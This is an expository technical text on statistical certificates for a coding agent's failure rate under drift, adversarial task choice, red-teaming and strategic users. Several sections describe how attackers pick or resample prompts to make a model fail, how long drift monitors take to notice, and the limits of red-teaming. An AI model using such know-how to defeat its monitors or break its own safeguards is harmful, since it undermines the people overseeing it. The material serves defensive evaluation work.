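*Bridging the Gap Between Practice and PAC-Bayes Theory in Few-Shot Meta-Learning* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when training tasks come with more examples than future tasks, a mismatch the evaluator can control. The paper's first bound includes a penalty for this difference. In an experiment where the system had to learn each new curve from five points, raising the number of points per training task from 5 towards 100 made the bound worse. The penalty disappears if the system adapts to each training task using only five points and the rest are used only to measure its error. In the same way, if new customers can supply only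 five old fixes, an evaluator should give the coding agent five per customer in the test, even if a hundred are available.

### Why the distance is usually unknown

Before the release, the company has no future tasks to compare with the old ones. Afterward, it can compare new bug reports with old ones, but nearly every report is unique. Two samples of 200 reports will have almost nothing in common even if the distribution hasn't changed, so the company can't estimate the total variation distance by counting matches. It can compare the shares of broad categories, but grouping tasks can reduce the distance and never increase it. If the mix of web and database bugs is stable, the bugs within each category may still have changed completely.

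Even unlimited access to the new reports wouldn't be enough to limit the failure rate without results from running the agent on them. Suppose all of next month's reports concern a programming language that was missing from the test. The agent might be able to fix all of these bugs or none of them, and the 200 test results and the text of the new reports would be the same either way. A procedure that uses only this data will therefore give a limit below 100% equally often in both cases. If the agent can fix none of the bugs, every such limit is false, so a procedure with 99% confidence can give one at most 1% of the time, which is too rarely to be useful.

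Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove results of this kind for learning. Their learner sees labelled examples from the old source and unlabelled ones from the new source. They examine three assumptions: that the two sets of inputs are similar, that one available classifier does well on both sources, and that the correct answer to any given input stays the same, which researchers often assume and call *covariate shift*. If either of the first two assumptions is missing, the remaining two do not guarantee successful learning. Covariate shift is a weak assumption because it does not constrain the correct answers for inputs that only the new source produces.

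Stronger assumptions make learning possible, but it can still require enormous samples. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that, even under very strong assumptions, the total sample size needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of the sample can be unlabelled examples from the new source, which are easier to obtain.

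For meta-learning, Lucas, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical bounds on estimation error for meta-learning*, derive a lower limit on the error of *any* method that has seen only some of the possible tasks. Suppose there are $J$ clearly different tasks, the learner has trained on $M$ of them, and it gets $k$ examples of a new one. Its worst-case error is at least

$$\psi\cdot\frac{\log_2(J-M)-k\alpha-1}{\log_2 J},$$

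where $\psi$ is the loss from an estimate that is off by half the minimum distance between tasks, and $\alpha$ limits how much one example can help to tell the tasks apart. The number of examples per training task doesn't appear, so even infinitely many would not reduce this limit.

If there are 1,024 tasks and the learner has trained on 992 of them, its worst-case error on a new task without any examples of it is still at least 40% of $\psi$, however much data it has from the old tasks. Five examples of the new task with $\alpha=0.5$ lower this bound to 15%, and ten remove it. The bound is for the worst case over tasks, so it doesn't contradict Baxter's bound on the average.

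### Reweighting the test

If the company knows the density ratios, it can correct for known tasks in new proportions. Write $w(z)=P_{\text{use}}(z)/P_{\text{test}}(z)$. As long as every task in use was possible in testing,

$$R_{\text{use}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[w(z)\,\ell(z)\big].$$

After a clean record, a weighted average of the test losses is zero whatever the weights are. A better method for the coding agent is to thin out the sample. If no ratio $w(z)$ exceeds $B$, the evaluator can keep each test task with probability $w(z)/B$, and the remaining tasks are independent draws from the new distribution. With $B=2$, about 100 of the 200 tasks remain, and a clean record on 100 gives a limit of 4.5%.

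In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on software that sorts customer requests by intent. The software answers only when it is confident enough, and the certificate is meant to ensure that at least 90% of its answers are right. When the share of out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the known intents, rose from about 6% in the original pool to 30%, only 75.3% of the old system's answers were right.

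Thinning the sample with the exact ratios raised this to 93.5%, which met the target, but the software then answered only 45.5% of requests. When Priye and colleagues had to estimate the ratios, the software answered 68.7% of requests, but only 86.7% of its answers were right, which is below the target. In practice, companies usually have to estimate the ratios.

A second experiment kept the requests the same but turned some confident correct answers into errors, as a change in conditions might. Because the requests had not changed, all the ratios were 1 and reweighting had no effect. When 5% of the confident correct answers became errors, a new labelled sample brought accuracy back to 91.3%, with the software answering about half of the requests. When 10% became errors, the software could not certify any answers.

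Reweighting can also do harm when a system learns from the reweighted data. Ben David and colleagues prove that some pairs of learning problems look identical from the available data, yet reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, study a company that promises both a maximum error rate and a minimum share of requests answered. Without the second promise, a system could meet the first by answering almost nothing. They assume covariate shift with density ratios of at most $B$. If the company knows only $B$, no procedure can in general match what is possible when the exact ratios are known, however many samples it has. Their practical method therefore assumes that the shift changes only the proportions of groups of inputs, which the company must define in advance.

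They compared several methods in 1,024 artificial settings:

| Method | Settings certified | Settings with statistically significant violations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ratios | 583 | 0 |
| Ratios estimated within fixed groups | 8 | 0 |
| Protection against the worst shift in a stated set | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated ratios treated as if exact | not comparable | 662 |

The two formal methods never gave a false certificate, but without exact ratios the company almost always had to refuse to give one. The same happened in a realistic test, where the labelled questions were about Wikipedia articles and the answers to be certified were to questions about news stories. The method that treated its estimates as exact did give certificates, but many of them were false.

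### Certificates for a stated amount of shift

A company that doesn't know the distance can state a limit for every distribution *within* a given distance of the tested one. It can express this radius as a total variation distance or as a maximum density ratio. If no task is more than $B$ times likelier in use than in testing, then

$$R_{\text{use}}\le B\,R_{\text{test}},$$

because no weight in the reweighting formula exceeds $B$. For a clean record, this gives the following limits at 99% confidence:

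| Largest shift covered | After 200 tasks | After 4.6 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 1 in a million |
| Total variation of 0.001 | 2.4% | about 1,000 in a million |
| Total variation of 0.05 | 7.3% | about 50,000 in a million |
| Density ratio of 2 | 4.6% | 2 in a million |
| Density ratio of 10 | 23% | 10 in a million |

For rare failures, a maximum density ratio is far more useful, because it multiplies a small limit instead of adding to it. But a finite maximum rules out new kinds of task, because their ratio is infinite. The company can combine the two. If at most 1% of tasks are new and no old task is more than twice as likely as before, the coding agent's limit is $1\%+2\times2.3\%=5.6\%$.

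These limits are valid without any forecast because each covers only a stated set of shifts. A customer still has to judge whether the real shift will stay within the radius. Past changes in the company's log are some evidence, but they show only how far the categories moved, and the next library update may differ from earlier ones.

### Detecting drift, and how long it takes

The company can also watch for a shift and withdraw the certificate when it finds one. Some shifts are obvious even without checking any answers. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) tested language models that classify network traffic, using a method that outputs a set of labels meant to include the right one 90% of the time. It calibrated the method on traffic from one data set and applied it to traffic from another. Two of the models still chose the right label 77–78%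 of the time, but their label sets never contained it, because their confidence no longer reached the threshold set on the first data set. Nothing in the certificate indicated this, but an operator could have noticed that many of the sets were empty.

A change in conditions that leaves the inputs alone is harder to spot, because someone has to check the results. A standard tool is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which *SHIFT-JEV* recommends alongside a test for changes in the labels that the model predicts. Suppose the coding agent fails on 2% of tasks and the company wants to know if this rises to 4%. After each checked task, it updates a score,

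$$S_t=\max\left(0,\ S_{t-1}+\log\frac{\text{probability of the result at 4\%}}{\text{probability of the result at 2\%}}\right).$$

A failure adds 0.69 to the score and a success subtracts 0.02. If the alarm sounds when the score reaches 9.2, false alarms will be at least 10,000 checked tasks apart on average. After a real rise to 4%, the score grows by about 0.008 per checked task, so the alarm takes roughly 1,200 checked tasks to sound. If the agent handles 10,000 tasks a day and the company checks 100 of them, that is 12 days, during which the agent makes about 2,400 more failures than it would have at the old rate.

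Priye and colleagues measured such delays in their experiment with changed outcomes. Their monitor checked the answers to 5% of requests. When 2.5% of the confident correct answers had become errors, it detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

Small shifts can do more damage than large ones before the alarm goes off. If the coding agent's failure rate rises from 2% to 2.5%, a CUSUM designed for that change needs about 15,600 checked tasks, or five months at 100 checks a day. By then the agent has made about 7,800 extra failures, more than three times as many as after the rise to 4%. Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Design for Online Meta-Learning with Task Boundary Detection*, found a related trade-off for systems that keep learning while they work. Such a system can try to detect a new task by watching for a sudden jump in its loss. If successive tasks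 are similar, what it has already learned remains more useful, but the jump is smaller and the system is more likely to miss the change.

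## When an adversary chooses the tasks

Ordinary drift can help or hurt the coding agent, but an adversary looks for tasks it fails on. If the agent fails on 2% of bug reports, ordinary customers see a failure 2% of the time. Someone who wants the agent to write a security hole into a customer's program will try to submit only reports from that 2%. How much the certificate limits what this person can do depends on how freely they can choose the reports.

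### How freely the adversary can choose

Suppose the adversary can make any bug report more common, but at most 10 times as common as in the tested source. The density-ratio formula for drift also works for a hostile shift, so the failure rate is at most 10 × 2.3%, or 23%. The adversary can reach this limit if the agent always fails on a fixed 2.3% of reports, because those reports can then make up 23% of the total. At a ratio of about 44, they can make up the whole total, so the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. An adversary who watches the results and changes the mix after every task can't do better as long as the agent stays the same, because the 23% limit applies to each task regardless of earlier ones.

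An adversary who can't influence the mix of tasks can still keep trying. At a failure rate of 2.3%, the agent has a 1% chance of passing 200 independent tasks in a row, and so a 10% chance of passing 100. If the adversary needs only one failure, drawing 100 independent tasks from the tested source therefore gives up to a 90% chance of success. Angell and colleagues saw a similar effect when they sampled thousands of responses to each harmful request.

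Repeated attempts are closely related to a shifted mix, because an adversary who draws 10 reports and submits only the most promising one makes no report more than 10 times as likely to arrive. The chance of a failure is then at most 21%, slightly below the general limit of 23%.

The certificate places no limit on an adversary who can pick any task. It allows failing tasks to make up as much as 2.3% of the source, and the adversary needs only one of them. Suppose the source could produce ten billion different reports, all equally likely, and the agent fails on one in a million. The adversary then has 10,000 failing reports to choose from, and can also write one that the source would never have produced. Finding such a report may take a lot of effort, which the certificate doesn't measure.

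With 99% confidence, a clean test record gives these upper limits on the adversary's chance of causing a failure:

| What the adversary can do | After 200 clean tests | After 4.6 million clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Submit one task, with no task more than 10 times likelier than in testing | 23% | 0.001% |
| Submit one task, with no task more than 100 times likelier | No limit | 0.01% |
| Draw 100 independent tasks | 90% | 0.01% |
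| Draw a million independent tasks | Almost 100% | 63% |
| Pick any task | No limit | No limit |

The company can often limit how many reports each person submits, even if it can't control their content. If the adversary writes 5% of all reports and ordinary customers write the rest, the overall failure rate is at most 7.2%. This limit is reassuring if a failure only wastes time, but a single report may be enough to get a database deleted.

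### Training on the worst tasks

Meta-learning usually minimises the average loss over tasks. Researchers who worry about hard tasks can instead minimise the loss on the worst task, or choose a compromise such as *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), studied in *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024). For a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$ is the average loss over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of tasks, so $\alpha = 0.9$ covers the worst tenth. *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm* (2023) points out that training on the average ($\alpha = 0$) and training on the worst case ($\alpha$ close to 1) are both special cases.

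If $\ell$ is the system's loss on a random task after it has adapted to that task, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\xi}\left\{\xi + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \ell-\xi)\big]\right\},$$

and the best $\xi$ is the loss that marks where the worst tasks begin. In practice, the training program samples a batch of tasks, lets the system adapt to each, and then updates the system using only the worst ones. With 20 tasks in a batch and $\alpha = 0.9$, that leaves two.

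CVaR also gives the exact worst-case average loss under the density-ratio adversary. This adversary can make any task at most $B$ times more likely, and does the most damage by putting all the probability on the worst $1/B$ of the source distribution, where the average loss is CVaR at $\alpha = 1-1/B$. Training on the worst tenth of tasks therefore prepares a system for an adversary who can make tasks up to 10 times more likely.

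Such training can make the agent safer, but it doesn't certify anything by itself. The coding agent's clean record already limits its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.9$ to 23%, however the company trained it, and establishing a lower limit takes more tests. Tails also take many tests to measure, since only about 20 of 200 tasks belong to the worst tenth. The bound that Lv and colleagues prove for new tasks gets looser as $1/(1-\alpha)$ grows, and this factor is 10 for the worst tenth of tasks and 100 for the worst hundredth.

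Worst-case training is a response to an adversary who can pick any task from a given set. Certifying the result would require checking every task in the set, which is possible if the set is small. For example, if 200 tests in each of fifty bug categories find no failures, the joint limit on the failure rate is 4.2%. An adversary who can choose the category, but has to take a random report from it, can't push the failure rate above that. If they can choose the report as well, there is again no limit. Worst-case training can also reduce average performance, and Lv and colleagues note that the loss was too large in earlier experiments.

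### A learned adversary

In *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2025) train a second neural network to act as the adversary. A few numbers describe each task, such as the height and starting point of a sine wave that the learner has to learn from five data points. The adversary starts from a simple distribution $p_0$ over these numbers, usually uniform, and moves probability towards tasks on which the learner does badly. The learner then trains on the new distribution, and the two take turns.

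A constraint is meant to stop the adversary from going too far:

$$KL(p_0\,\|\,p_{\text{adv}})\le\kappa.$$

This limit is weaker than a cap on the density ratio. Suppose the adversary keeps 90% of the original mixture and puts the other 10% on its favourite task. The divergence is then at most $\log(1/0.9)$, or about 0.105, however rare that task was originally. For the coding agent, a limit of 0.105 lets the adversary raise the failure rate from 2.3% to 12% this way. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues replace the strict limit with a penalty on moving away from $p_0$, so they don't fix the distance in advance.

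They compared five ways of training on sine waves, using 500 test tasks from each distribution. The table gives mean squared errors, so lower is better:

| What training minimises | Random tasks | Worst half of random tasks | Adversary's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.499 | 0.858 | 0.508 |
| Worst-case loss | 0.539 | 0.868 | 0.548 |
| CVaR | 0.479 | 0.793 | 0.499 |
| Loss on the worst group of tasks | 0.481 | 0.816 | 0.502 |
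| Loss against the learned adversary | 0.459 | 0.782 | 0.405 |

The learner trained against the learned adversary did best in every column, including on ordinary random tasks. But the last column favors this learner, because it had trained against the same adversary that chose those tasks. Its error on them was even lower than on random tasks, so by the end the adversary was no longer producing tasks that were hard for it. In the experiments with simulated pendulums, the adversary's tasks were still harder for the learner, with errors 5–8% above those on random tasks. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalty, the adversary concentrated on a narrow range of waves, and the learner then did badly on ordinary ones.

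Their Theorem 2 bounds the risk against the trained adversary when $p_0$ is uniform. The adversary moves tasks around through $M$ reversible transformations. If each of these can squeeze distances between tasks by at most a factor $\ell_a$, and $d$ numbers describe a task, then no task becomes more than

$$B=\ell_a^{Md}$$

times likelier. This allows the adversary a lot of room. With two numbers per task and five transformations, a factor of 1.26 already permits a ratio of 10, and a factor of 2 permits a ratio of 1,024.

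For losses between 0 and 1 and $K$ tasks drawn from $p_0$, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{risk}\le\text{reweighted training error}+2^{5/4}B^2\left(\frac{C\log\frac{2eK}{C}+\log\frac4\delta}{K}\right)^{3/8},$$

where $C$ measures how flexible the learner is. With a million tasks, $C=10$, a ratio of 10 and 95% confidence, the last term is about 8.5, although no risk can exceed 1. The lemma behind the theorem needs only $B$ where the theorem has $B^2$. Even with that improvement, the term is 0.85, which is close to vacuous.

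The theorem also covers only one adversary, because the weights in the training error come from the distribution that this network learned. The bound would not apply to another adversary that had the same maximum ratio but concentrated on different tasks. The method requires someone to describe every task with a few numbers. Wang and colleagues point out that such numbers can be unavailable even for few-shot image classification, and they would be hard to find for bug reports.

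### Regret when nobody assumes a distribution

Online learning theory can do without a distribution altogether, because it makes a different promise. Suppose the company has to decide, for each customer, how confident the agent must be before it applies a fix without human review. The company can adjust this setting after every report. Each customer is a task with $m$ reports, and the loss on each report depends on the setting. The *regret* on a task is the company's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed setting in hindsight:

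$$\text{regret}_t=\sum_{i=1}^m \ell_{t,i}(\theta_{t,i})-\min_\theta\sum_{i=1}^m\ell_{t,i}(\theta).$$

Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar (2019), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods*, bound the average of this regret over a sequence of tasks, whoever chose the sequence. Their learner uses gradient descent, which moves the setting a little after each report in the direction that would have reduced the loss. If it starts at $\phi$, takes steps of size $\eta$, and the best setting for the task is $\theta^*$, then

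$$\text{regret}_t\le\frac{\|\theta^*-\phi\|^2}{2\eta}+\eta G^2m,$$

where $G$ limits how steeply the loss can change. The first term is small if the starting point was good, so the learner can improve by starting each new task near the average of the settings that turned out best on earlier tasks.

With 100 reports per customer, $G=1$ and the best step size, regret is at most 14 if the starting point is at distance 1 from the best setting, and at most 1.4 if the distance is 0.1. Khodak and colleagues show that the learner can find a good starting point and step size while working through the tasks, and that the extra regret per task disappears as the number of tasks grows. They also prove a version in which the best starting point moves over time, and the regret bound grows with how far it moves. Both results need *convex* losses, whose graphs curve upwards like a bowl, but the loss of a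 large neural network isn't convex in its parameters.

Low regret means that the learner did almost as well as the best fixed choice, but that choice may be unsafe. If the best setting would have failed on 30 of a customer's 100 reports, a learner with a regret of 1.4 can have a total loss of 31.4. If an adversary submits only bugs that the agent gets wrong under every setting, the agent fails every time with zero regret. Regret can also be low even if the learner makes a single catastrophic error. A regret bound limits the failure rate only if someone knows that a good fixed choice exists for the tasks that will arrive, which is hard to establish when an adversary chooses them.

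A bound for the next customer also requires the usual assumption that tasks are i.i.d. draws from one distribution. Khodak and colleagues rely on it in their Theorem 5.1 to convert low regret into low risk on a new task.

Later results apply even when the learner gets less feedback. Suppose the company chooses among 1,000 prompts for each bug and sees only how well the chosen one worked. Balcan, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Adversarial Bandits*, bound the regret in this setting with no assumptions about how the sequence of tasks arises. If the best prompt for each customer turns out to be one of the same two, the regret over 1,000 reports from a customer approaches about 120 as the number of customers grows, ignoring constant factors. A method that starts afresh with each customer can't guarantee regret below about 1,000, which is the maximum possible over 1,000 reports.

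Their adversary may know the algorithm but can't react to what the learner does. *Meta-Learning Adversarial Bandit Algorithms* (Khodak, Osadchiy and colleagues, 2023) requires the adversary to fix all of a task's losses when the task begins. Its bound is never much worse than the standard one for separate tasks, and it tolerates some unusual tasks if their share of the total shrinks toward zero. Neither result covers an attacker who reads the system's last answer before writing the next request, as real attackers usually do.

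### Simple rules that an adversary makes unlearnable

When predictions are yes-or-no, an unrestricted adversary can keep even the regret high. Suppose an agent can handle files up to some unknown length, and a monitor must predict whether it will handle each new one. If the files are chosen at random, the monitor can soon estimate the cutoff almost exactly. But an adversary can send a file whose length is in the middle of the range where the cutoff could still lie. Either outcome is consistent with some cutoff in that range, so the adversary can make the monitor's prediction wrong. If lengths can be any real number, the adversary can repeat this forever.

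The *VC dimension* of a set of rules is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way, and it determines how hard learning is from i.i.d. examples. The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner, even when one of the rules labels every input correctly. Cutoffs have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, as *Online Learning* (2011) notes.

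A cap on the density ratio solves this problem. In Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, the adversary picks a new distribution in every round after seeing all previous rounds, but can make no input more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. If $1/\sigma$ is 10 and the uncertain range covers 0.1% of all lengths, the adversary can hit that range at most 1% of the time. With this cap, the regret again depends on the VC dimension.

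To prove this, Haghtalab and colleagues show that a larger random sample will almost certainly contain everything the adversary submits. For a ratio of 10 and 1,000 rounds, about 110 uniform draws per round make this 99% certain. So if an event is very unlikely to happen anywhere in the larger sample, it is also unlikely to happen to the learner.

*Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) gives the resulting bound on expected regret over $T$ rounds as

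$$\sqrt{T\cdot\text{VC}\cdot\log(T/\sigma)}$$

and notes that weaker limits on the adversary can replace the strict cap. For the monitor and 10,000 files, this comes to 339 extra mistakes with a ratio of 10 and 372 with a ratio of 100. An adversary with ten times the ratio therefore adds less than 10% to the monitor's regret bound, but can multiply the coding agent's failure rate by ten. The monitor learns from the files that the adversary keeps sending, while the coding agent stays the same. The numbers are less encouraging for large models. With a VC dimension of a million, the bound is far above 10,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds.

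### Whether hard-to-compute mistake bounds stop attackers

In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) apply the Littlestone dimension to language models that should refuse or safely answer restricted requests. They treat the model's answer as a series of predictions, one per token (a word or piece of a word), and count a mistake wherever a token departs from the safest answer. The Littlestone dimension of the set of safe answers gives the lowest mistake bound any learner could guarantee.

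Spelda and Stritecky combine this with Manurangsi and Rubinstein's theorem that no efficient algorithm can approximate the Littlestone dimension for every set of rules, assuming a standard conjecture about hard logic problems. So if people can only send prompts and check which tokens occur in safe answers, they can't efficiently work out the mistake bound. Spelda and Stritecky call this "safety symmetry" because it applies to honest users and attackers alike. They think it favours safety, since attackers can't predictably break the model's alignment.

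The conclusion about attackers doesn't follow, because an attacker doesn't need to know how many mistakes a model could make in the worst case and can send requests until one works. Spelda and Stritecky accept that attacks remain possible. They also report that prompts that work on one model are known to work on others, which helps an attacker predict which prompts will work.

The theorem also rules out a single efficient method that works for *all* sets of rules, including ones constructed to be hard. It doesn't show that the safe answers of any actual model form a hard set. And the number of wrong tokens is a poor measure of harm, because a harmless paraphrase can differ from the preferred answer in almost every token, while a dangerous answer might differ from it by a single "not".

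Spelda and Stritecky's demonstration uses a handful of prompts, all about what follows from the difficulty of computing the Littlestone dimension. They took a sentence from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's paper as the safe answer. When they supplied the paper, four models from OpenAI and Google began their answers with that sentence, as predicted. This shows that models can find a sentence in a document, but not that attackers have a hard time without the document. In another test, a single misleading request produced an answer that Spelda and Stritecky classed as unaligned.

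The argument does support the narrower conclusion that a company can't count on computing a worst-case mistake bound for an arbitrary set of safe answers. But the coding agent's 2.3% didn't depend on the Littlestone dimension, so certificates based on random tests are unaffected.

### What red-teaming certifies

Companies look for such failures by *red-teaming*, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. If a red team gets the coding agent to delete a test database, then that version of the agent can do so under those conditions. This finding doesn't depend on any assumption about the task distribution, and successful tests elsewhere can't disprove it. However, the number of failures found isn't a failure rate. A team that finds 30 in a week has shown that at least 30 exist, but the agent could fail on a tenth of all tasks or a billionth.

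A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Spelda and Stritecky note that testing before release can't ensure that developers find every vulnerability. But an evaluator can get a certificate from a failed search by treating each attempt as a task. Suppose the company picks 200 testers at random from a large pool, gives each a week alone with the agent, and none of them succeeds. With 99% confidence, another tester from the same pool has at most a 2.3% chance of succeeding in a week. If 100 such people each spend a week attacking the agent after its release, the chance that at least one succeeds could still be as high as 90%.

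This limit applies only to searches of the same kind and effort. It doesn't cover testers who have a month instead of a week, better tools, or access to the model's parameters. It also holds only if the testers work independently. If the 200 work in 20 teams of ten, and each team succeeds or fails together, the limit rises to 21%. Running a fixed list of harmful prompts is also a different kind of search, and a model that passes it may still fail when someone revises a prompt after each refusal.

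When the company fixes a failure that the red team found, it creates a new version of the agent, so the earlier failed attempts tested only the old one. If the team keeps searching and the company keeps fixing until a week passes without a discovery, that week is weak evidence, because over enough weeks one will probably pass without a discovery by luck. A better procedure is to freeze the repaired agent and give it to new testers for a period fixed in advance. Even then, the limit applies only to a week's work with the tools those testers had, and attackers may have better tools a year later.

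## When users respond to the system and its certificate

A *strategic user* is someone who changes what they ask, or how they ask it, in response to how the system behaves or what its certificate promises. Most of the coding agent's customers do this to get their bugs fixed quickly and without much effort. This can raise the agent's failure rate, but unlike attackers, strategic users don't want it to fail, and they have some reason to stop because the failures hurt them too. However, they usually far outnumber attackers, and the company can't block them, because they are its customers.

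### When people know the rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting inputs. Contestant reads the rule and may alter the input, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so altering the input is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2. Jury wants to judge the original input correctly. In the paper's example, the number of books in a household predicts how well a child will do at school. If a school admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill the attic with unread books to get their child admitted.

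The coding agent could run into the same problem. Suppose the company scores bug reports from 1 to 100 for detail, and all scores are equally common. The agent fails on 1% of reports that score 50 or more and on half of the others, because a vague report often means nobody understands the bug. The company therefore sends reports that score 50 or more to the agent, which responds in minutes, and the rest to a slow human queue. On old reports, this rule gives the agent a failure rate of 1%.

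Once customers learn the rule, they will pad their reports by up to 19 points to get past the queue if each point costs them 0.1. Reports that would have scored 31 to 49 now reach the agent, but the padding hasn't made those bugs any easier to fix. These reports account for 19 of the 70 original scores that now get through, and the agent's failure rate rises from 1% to 14%.

The company can fix this by raising the pass mark to 69. A customer can pad a report that deserves 50 points up to 69 with 1.9 units of effort, but a report that deserves 49 would take 2.0, which isn't worth it. The agent then gets exactly the reports it should, but customers with good reports have to pad them. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this wasted effort the "cost of strategy".

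To choose 69, the company had to know what padding costs. Hardt and colleagues show that Jury can learn a nearly optimal rule efficiently if the cost of changing input $x$ into $y$ is *separable*, meaning that it has the form

$$c(x,y)=\max\{0,\ c_2(y)-c_1(x)\}.$$

In that case, everyone who needs to change aims for the accepted input with the lowest cost, and whether the change is worth that cost to them depends only on $c_1(x)$. Jury then only has to pick one cutoff. For general cost functions, even finding a rule close to the best one is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. Keeping the rule secret is also unreliable, because people can work out a lot about it from its decisions.

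### Models that change their own data

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study a more general problem, in which using a model affects the data it is later used on. Strategic classification is a special case, but the effect can also occur without anyone gaming the model. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

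They represent the effect by a *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of cases that arises when a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. The model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on that distribution,

$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

Changing $\theta$ changes both the predictions and the cases, so a model can be good in two senses. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model is the best one for the distribution it creates, so retraining on data from that distribution leaves it unchanged.

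Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, a 50% forecast gives a 70% chance of heads. Forecasting 70% raises the chance to 74%, and forecasting 74% raises it to 74.8%. Retraining settles at 75%, where the forecast and the true chance agree, so that model is stable. The optimal model forecasts 83%, which raises the true chance to 77%. Its forecast is wrong, but it makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. A system can therefore lower its measured risk by influencing people as well as by predicting them better.

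Retraining does not always settle down. If the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½, and 1 otherwise, retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. To rule this out, Perdomo and colleagues assume that similar models create similar distributions. The map is *$\varepsilon$-sensitive* if

$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

Here $W_1$ is the *earth mover's distance*, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. Let $\gamma$ be the minimum curvature of the loss and $\beta$ a limit on how fast its slope can change. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

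$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from that model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this bound is ½, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold. If it is 1 or more, retraining can fail to converge.

The theorem, like the regret bounds for gradient descent, doesn't cover large neural networks, because their losses aren't convex. A stable model can also be dangerous. If customers respond to every new version by submitting tasks that no available model can do, retraining may converge to a model that fails most of the time.

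### Certifying the tasks that a release creates

The coding agent's 200 test tasks came from customers who didn't have the agent yet. The certificate limits its risk on the distribution $\mathcal{D}_0$ that those customers produced, but after the release it will face $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. If 10% of use moves to tasks on which the agent fails half the time, and the rest stays as it was, the limit becomes

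$$0.9\times2.3\%+0.1\times50\%\approx7.1\%.$$

If we knew only that at most 10% of use would shift, we would have to add the full ten percentage points to the bound, as with any total variation shift of that size, raising it from 2.3% to 12.3%.

A limit on how strongly users respond can repair the certificate. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, build such a limit into a gradual release. A setting $\lambda$ controls how cautious the system is, and the most cautious value causes no loss at all. The company starts there, collects data, and moves to the least cautious $\lambda$ that satisfies

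$$\text{observed loss}+\text{confidence width}+\tau\,(\lambda_{\text{old}}-\lambda)\le\alpha.$$

The observed loss is the loss the new setting would have caused on data collected under the old one. The confidence width allows for chance, and $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable risk. The last term guards against users' reactions, and $\tau$ must be at least as large as the true sensitivity. After each move, the company collects new data from users who have reacted to the new setting and repeats the calculation, until further steps become too small to be worthwhile. With probability $1-\delta$, every setting along the way keeps the risk below $\alpha$.

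For the coding agent, $\lambda$ could be the share of fixes that a person reviews before they go out. The company wants bad fixes to go out on at most 5% of reports. It assumes that each percentage-point cut in review changes what customers submit in a way that raises this rate by at most 0.1 points. To have 99% confidence over as many as ten rounds, it needs 99.9% confidence in each, so a test on 200 reports with no failures gives an upper limit of 3.4%. That leaves 1.6 points as a guard against changes in what customers submit, so review can fall from 100% to 84%. Reducing review to zero takes seven rounds, each with 200 new reports and no failures.

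Li and colleagues tested their method on real credit data with simulated reactions, in which applicants could cut their predicted risk of default by 30 percentage points if that got them accepted. The method kept the risk below its target, even with some guards smaller than the theorem requires. But the researchers could measure the sensitivity $\tau$ because they had designed the simulated reactions. A company has to guess it from what it knows about its customers. It also has to make each round long enough, since customers who take six months to get used to the agent won't show their full reaction in two weeks.

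A pilot can supply part of the missing information. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds that depend on the *performative response rate*, the share of people whose data change in response to the model's predictions. The paper illustrates one bound with German records of people who had just lost their jobs. Job centres could use a model to predict who will stay unemployed and send those people to training, which would change who stays unemployed.

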